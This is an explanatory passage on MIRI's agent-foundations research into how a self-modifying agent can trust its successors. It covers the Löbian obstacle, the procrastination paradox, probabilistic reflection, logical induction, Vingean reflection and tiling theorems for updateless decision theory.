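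An agent whose theory proves only truths can't procrastinate forever, because it waits only after proving that the button will be pressed. Both the finite tower and parametric polymorphism therefore avoid endless procrastination. In the finite tower, the agent at the bottom has no successor to rely on, so it has to press the button itself. With parametric polymorphism, if the goal is to have the button pressed within κ steps, the proof has to work when κ is 0, so the agent must press it immediately.

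*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes a repair to the waterfall that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano. In the new sequence, Tₙ replaces the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ with a single extra axiom, that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, again on condition that n doesn't encode a contradiction in ZFC. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, this axiom is true, and all the theories in the sequence prove only truths.

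Consistency is enough when the goal is that something never happens, such as "the world is never destroyed". If such a statement is false, it fails at some particular moment, and PA can prove this by calculation, provided that a computer could in principle work out the state of the world at any given time. A theory that proved the false statement would therefore also prove its negation and be inconsistent. So if Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent using Tₙ can accept what Tₙ₊₁ proves about such goals. The agent's confidence in its successor doesn't extend to the claim that the button will eventually be pressed, because if nobody ever presses it, there is no single moment that shows the claim is false.

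| Construction | Approved handovers | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| PA or ZFC alone | none | pressed at once |
| Tower starting at T₅ | five | pressed after at most five handovers |
| Waterfall with full soundness | unlimited | never pressed |
| Waterfall with consistency only | unlimited, for goals of the "never" kind | pressed |
| Parametric polymorphism | unlimited, for goals stated in terms of κ | pressed |

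Each theory in the repaired waterfall is still weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, which is one standard measure of a theory's strength. This is because no sequence of ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, can decrease forever.

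Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that adds up rewards over time, giving later ones less weight. This limits the total weight of all rewards after a given time, so a claim about the infinite total can be rewritten as a claim that some inequality holds however far ahead one looks. This discounting also removes the paradox's assumption that the agent doesn't care when the button is pressed.

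### What remained to be solved

A solution without a descending sequence or an unspecified number would let an agent keep the same true theory through all its rewrites and approve successors whatever their goal. It would also have to rule out waiting forever. These demands are in tension. Fallenstein and Soares observe that an agent using plain ZFC gets the button pressed because it can't approve waiting, so the Löbian obstacle prevents endless delay in this case. In 2014 they still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

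Later progress was mostly in other directions. In a report MIRI released in December 2014, Soares showed that an environment meets the conditions for tiling if it is described by a certain kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others. This extends the earlier proof to more environments without changing its logic. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned to practical theorem-proving in the first paper assessed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They gave HOL, a proof-checking program based on higher-order logic, a way to pass from "φ is provable" to φ. As Löb's theorem would suggest, this required a strong extra assumption, which they took from set theory. They then applied the method to "model polymorphism", a relative of parametric polymorphism.

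### Is a safety proof for each change enough?

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics at the October 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy, thought the problem might be avoidable. In an online exchange with Fallenstein, he suggested that an AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed modification. Some safe modifications have no such proof, but the AI could do without them because it chooses its own modifications and can pick ones that are easy to verify. Engineers do something similar when they simplify a program's possible states into a small number of groups and check every transition between them, and such methods work well on fairly complex software.

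Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this proposal, and that the difficulty had nothing to do with safe changes that lack proofs. Steinhardt considered his rule safe because he assumed that a modification with a safety proof really is safe. If the AI's successor follows the same rule, the AI has to make the same assumption about the successor's proofs, which Löb's theorem prevents. Checking the successor's behaviour in detail wouldn't be enough, because the millionth AI in the line would follow design principles that neither the programmers nor the first AI could understand. The argument for its safety would have to cover, in general, how each AI builds the next.

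Fallenstein was right about the logic. Requiring a proof for each change does not by itself let the agent approve a successor that will keep making changes under the same rule. But Steinhardt's approach covers more than the talk's framing might suggest. For example, an agent that replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both always give the same output. If a change only has to leave the agent no worse off than staying as it is, that proof may be enough, without assuming that the agent's theory is sound. The obstacle matters for changes that give the successor new abilities, whose results the parent can't foresee.

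Steinhardt's deeper objection was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that MIRI had given no concrete example of an AI that would run into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, since nobody could yet write down a general AI. Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it could make anyone confident enough to approve a billion successive rewrites. Steinhardt accepted that this was close to their main disagreement. He thought some form of reasoning closer to the human kind would likely be safe enough for a self-modifying AI without being subject to Löb's theorem.

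## Trusting a successor under uncertainty

Steinhardt's preference for a looser kind of reasoning had a parallel in Yudkowsky's own probabilistic programme, which the talk's abstract offered as an optional third topic. Paul Christiano had brought the programme's central idea to a week-long MIRI workshop in November 2012. Yudkowsky recalls in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that he, Christiano, Herreshoff and Barasz spent the week proving that one version after another would fail. A day after the workshop should have ended, they found one that seemed to work.

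### Probability instead of truth

The parent's argument for building a successor relied on the step "whatever T proves is true". To state this in a single sentence, the parent needs a formula in its own language that means "is true". Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory as expressive as PA has such a formula. Suppose a theory had one, True(φ), and proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to "L is not true". The theory would then prove that L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction.

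Logicians have two standard responses, according to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They can define truth for one language in a stronger one, which leads to a tower like the one in which T₅ justifies trust in T₄, or they can accept that some sentences, such as L, are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying because no one can state in such a language which sentences lack a truth value, and many harmless self-referential statements lack one too.

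Their reasoner instead assigns each sentence φ a probability, P(φ). Its language contains a symbol for P, so it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The assignment has to be coherent, a condition that *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* breaks down into three axioms. Tautologies get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The reflection principle then adds, for all rational numbers a and b:

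*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

A reasoner that gives a conjecture a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on.

The test case is a probabilistic relative of L. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is below 1/2".

1. If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that it was. That is what G states, so P(G) would be 1, which is not below 1/2.
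2. If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that too, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.
3. The only value left is exactly 1/2.

This value causes no contradiction, because the principle never makes the reasoner certain that P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner knows P(G) to within any margin, however small, and gives even odds on whether it is slightly below 1/2. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the reasoner would know the exact value, conclude that G is false, and give it probability 0.

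This argument finds the right value for one sentence. The proof that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any candidate assignment, consider the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b about the candidate. The task is to find a candidate that belongs to its own set. With G alone, if a candidate gives G a probability below 1/2, its set contains only the value 1, and if it gives G a probability above 1/2, its set contains only 0. If it gives G exactly 1/2, its set contains every value from 0 to 1, including 1/2, so the candidate belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a candidate in general if, roughly, every candidate's set is non-empty and contains all mixtures of its members, and membership is preserved when candidates and members converge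 to limits.

The match leaves an infinitesimal error, since P(G) is 1/2 but the reasoner still gives a 50 per cent chance that it is lower. A co-author, replying to a critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, called this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. The proof also shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no algorithm for it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later reported a partial remedy by Sam Eisenstat and that post's author. For some reflective assignments, a program can produce guesses that converge on the right probabilities, although nobody can tell how close a given guess is.

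The abstract MIRI published for the talk described such errors as ones that "can be safely ignored". A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* offered an example in which they matter. In it, G means "P(G) is below 0.1", which by the same argument gets probability 0.1. An agent can choose A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or B, which always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent is certain it will choose B. To evaluate A, it computes the probability of G given that it chooses A, which is a ratio of two infinitesimal quantities. The principle doesn't constrain that ratio, so it can exceed one half. A then looks worth less than 5, and the agent chooses B, as it expected. Another commenter had run into similar problems and suspected that the principle was too weak to guide an agent that evaluates actions this way.

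Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

### Logical induction

A computable version has to deal with logical uncertainty, MIRI's term for a kind of ignorance that standard probability theory leaves out. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates it with a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. In the standard theory, anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will fall into, but a real reasoner may know every part of the machine without having worked that out.

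Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs undermines a classic argument for obeying the laws of probability. The argument is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is sure to lose money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that someone who has worked out more of the consequences of your beliefs can always make a Dutch book against you. No finite reasoner can meet the standard of avoiding every Dutch book, so the standard needs to be weaker.

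Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, logical induction, in 2016. They treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices meet the standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They also gave an algorithm that meets this standard, whereas Christiano's existence proof gave no algorithm. On any day, the algorithm has priced only finitely many sentences, and it improves the prices over time. For the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 1/2", the price approaches 1/2, much as P(G) does.

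The market also produces a form of self-trust. If today's prices differed predictably from the market's expected later prices, a trader could profit from the difference, so over time today's prices come to match the expected later ones. A logical inductor therefore gives a sentence a probability of about 0.9 or more, conditional on its later price for that sentence being above 0.9. This doesn't require computing the later price or assuming the soundness schema.

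These guarantees hold only in the long run, and early probabilities can be almost anything. They also cover only beliefs, so a parent that trusts its successor's probabilities still needs a reason to expect the successor to act on them in the parent's interest.

### Vingean reflection

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the difficulty of foreseeing those actions after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Their "Vingean principle" is that a parent can't check in advance what a smarter successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would know all the successor's choices, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies this to chess, where anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue.

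A spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to win, because they know how it selects moves and how well it does so. In the 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares argued that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors in similarly abstract terms. People often reason about themselves this way. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but not each turn of the wheel, and trusts their future self with the details.

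In the abstract of their report, which MIRI published in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares note that the usual theory of rational choice does not reflect the principle. An expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Since the theory assumes that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, an agent that knows its successor will act rationally also knows what the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore concentrated on agents that use proofs, which can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them, though they thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs.

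Seen this way, the question in tiling is what a parent needs to know about a successor's *way of reasoning* to expect good results from it. Löb's theorem explains why one answer, "its proofs are sound because mine are", doesn't work. *Embedded Agency* describes a narrow path between agents that fall into this kind of inconsistency and agents that trust their future selves without good reason and may put off their tasks forever. Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid both problems. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, many of the logical obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Fallenstein's 2014 working paper on the subject is titled *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*.

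Successors may not need a theory of their own. The agenda concedes in a footnote that an agent with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would also reason well about successors. It still treats them separately because human designers are fallible and mistakes here would be especially serious. That is a good reason to check how an agent reasons about successors, but a weaker reason to expect the theory to need special principles.

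### From good enough to best

Most of the early tiling results concern *satisficers*, agents that accept any action above some threshold. The proof-based agent is a satisficer because it acts on any proof that an action achieves its goal. A maximiser is harder to handle because its designers have to show that leaving the successor unchanged is at least as good as every available modification.

In their 2013 abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe "a very crude extension" of their model to probabilistic environments and expected utility. The extension does not provide a general rule for making decisions, and they call the search for a fundamental criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents an open problem. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results still applied only to limited procedures such as satisficing.

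The mathematician Stuart Armstrong had already noticed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its proof fails if "provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.99". The proof repeatedly combines φ → ψ with φ to get ψ. If both premises have probability 0.99, ψ is guaranteed a probability of only 0.98, and the loss grows with every step.

Replacing "provable" with "has probability 1" fixes that problem but creates another. The proof also requires the reasoner to be certain that it is certain, but a reasoner that satisfies Christiano's principle knows its probabilities only to within a margin. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 1". By the same argument as for G, H must have probability exactly 1, so the reasoner is certain of H and also certain that its probability for H is below 1.

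Armstrong's observation removes an objection but doesn't show that any probabilistic agent will leave its successor alone. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with the observation and note that he gave no positive result based on it.

There is some reason to look for a reflectively stable agent among expected utility maximisers. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* considers agents whose choices depend only on the chances of different outcomes. It adds a stability condition, motivated by a retiring leader who has to choose a successor, and concludes that agents that meet it maximise expected utility. The converse doesn't hold, since the most familiar kinds of maximiser are not stable.

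### Choosing policies in advance

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different moments, a human and an AI, or an AI and its successor.

Their example of an agent that fails this test uses a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $10, so its earlier self would want to rewrite it.

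Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent gives the response it would have chosen to commit to before observing anything, so it pays. In Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation.

UDT 1.1 has a very short tiling theorem. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what an agent does, not how it comes to do it. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as a policy that behaves identically without it, so no modification is strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has already settled everything. No later decision is left to trust, and the theorem bypasses Vingean reflection.

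They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others. This creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks the other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it should press red, so it can end up with two reds even though two greens earn more. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases.

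In their main theorem, the agent sees an observation *o* and considers a self-modification *m*, which would force it to take a particular action on seeing a different observation, *o′*. The theorem allows *m* to change only this one response, and *m* may not force further self-modification. The argument compares *m* with ordinary actions in five steps:

1. *m* is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical from outside, on the supposition that the agent will take the forced action at *o′* anyway. This is a stricter fairness assumption.
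2. That pair of actions can't be worth more than the best possible pair, made up of an ordinary action at *o* and any action at *o′*.
3. The agent assumes that it will do at least as well if its response at *o′* is "whichever action belongs to the best pair", even though it may not know which action that is.
4. The agent is certain that this action is also the one that looks best when it considers *o′* alone. This assumption excludes the button problem.
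5. The agent is certain that at *o′* it will take the action that looks best, because it knows that it follows UDT 1.0. The supposition about *o′* therefore adds nothing that it didn't already believe, and can be dropped.

This leaves the value of the best ordinary action at *o*. The self-modification is worth no more than that, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer it.

Unlike the short theorem, this one lets the agent trust a decision it can't predict, because the agent knows the rule behind the decision. The theorem doesn't cover ties, however, so an agent could still modify itself when it considers the change equally good. The later decision-maker also has the same goals and starting beliefs as the earlier one, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to a more capable successor.

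Much of the argument depends on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle, since the agent's estimate has to be as good as if it had found the best action itself. The theorem also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's reflective probabilities could in principle make this coherent, but no practical program could compute them. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

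For a more realistic theorem, they would start from logical induction. But UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would have to use what it learned later without losing the advantages of committing early.

A variant of the mugging shows when this makes sense. Omega uses a biased coin and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless heads is more than 10/11 likely. If Omega instead averages its prediction over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define such an agent.

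One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One proposal is to use the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to extend the prices to these long sentences, so that each day's change in beliefs becomes an ordinary probabilistic update. His conditions still allow an inductor whose long-sentence prices imply certainty that no price will ever change, which means it had given probability zero to every change that actually occurs.
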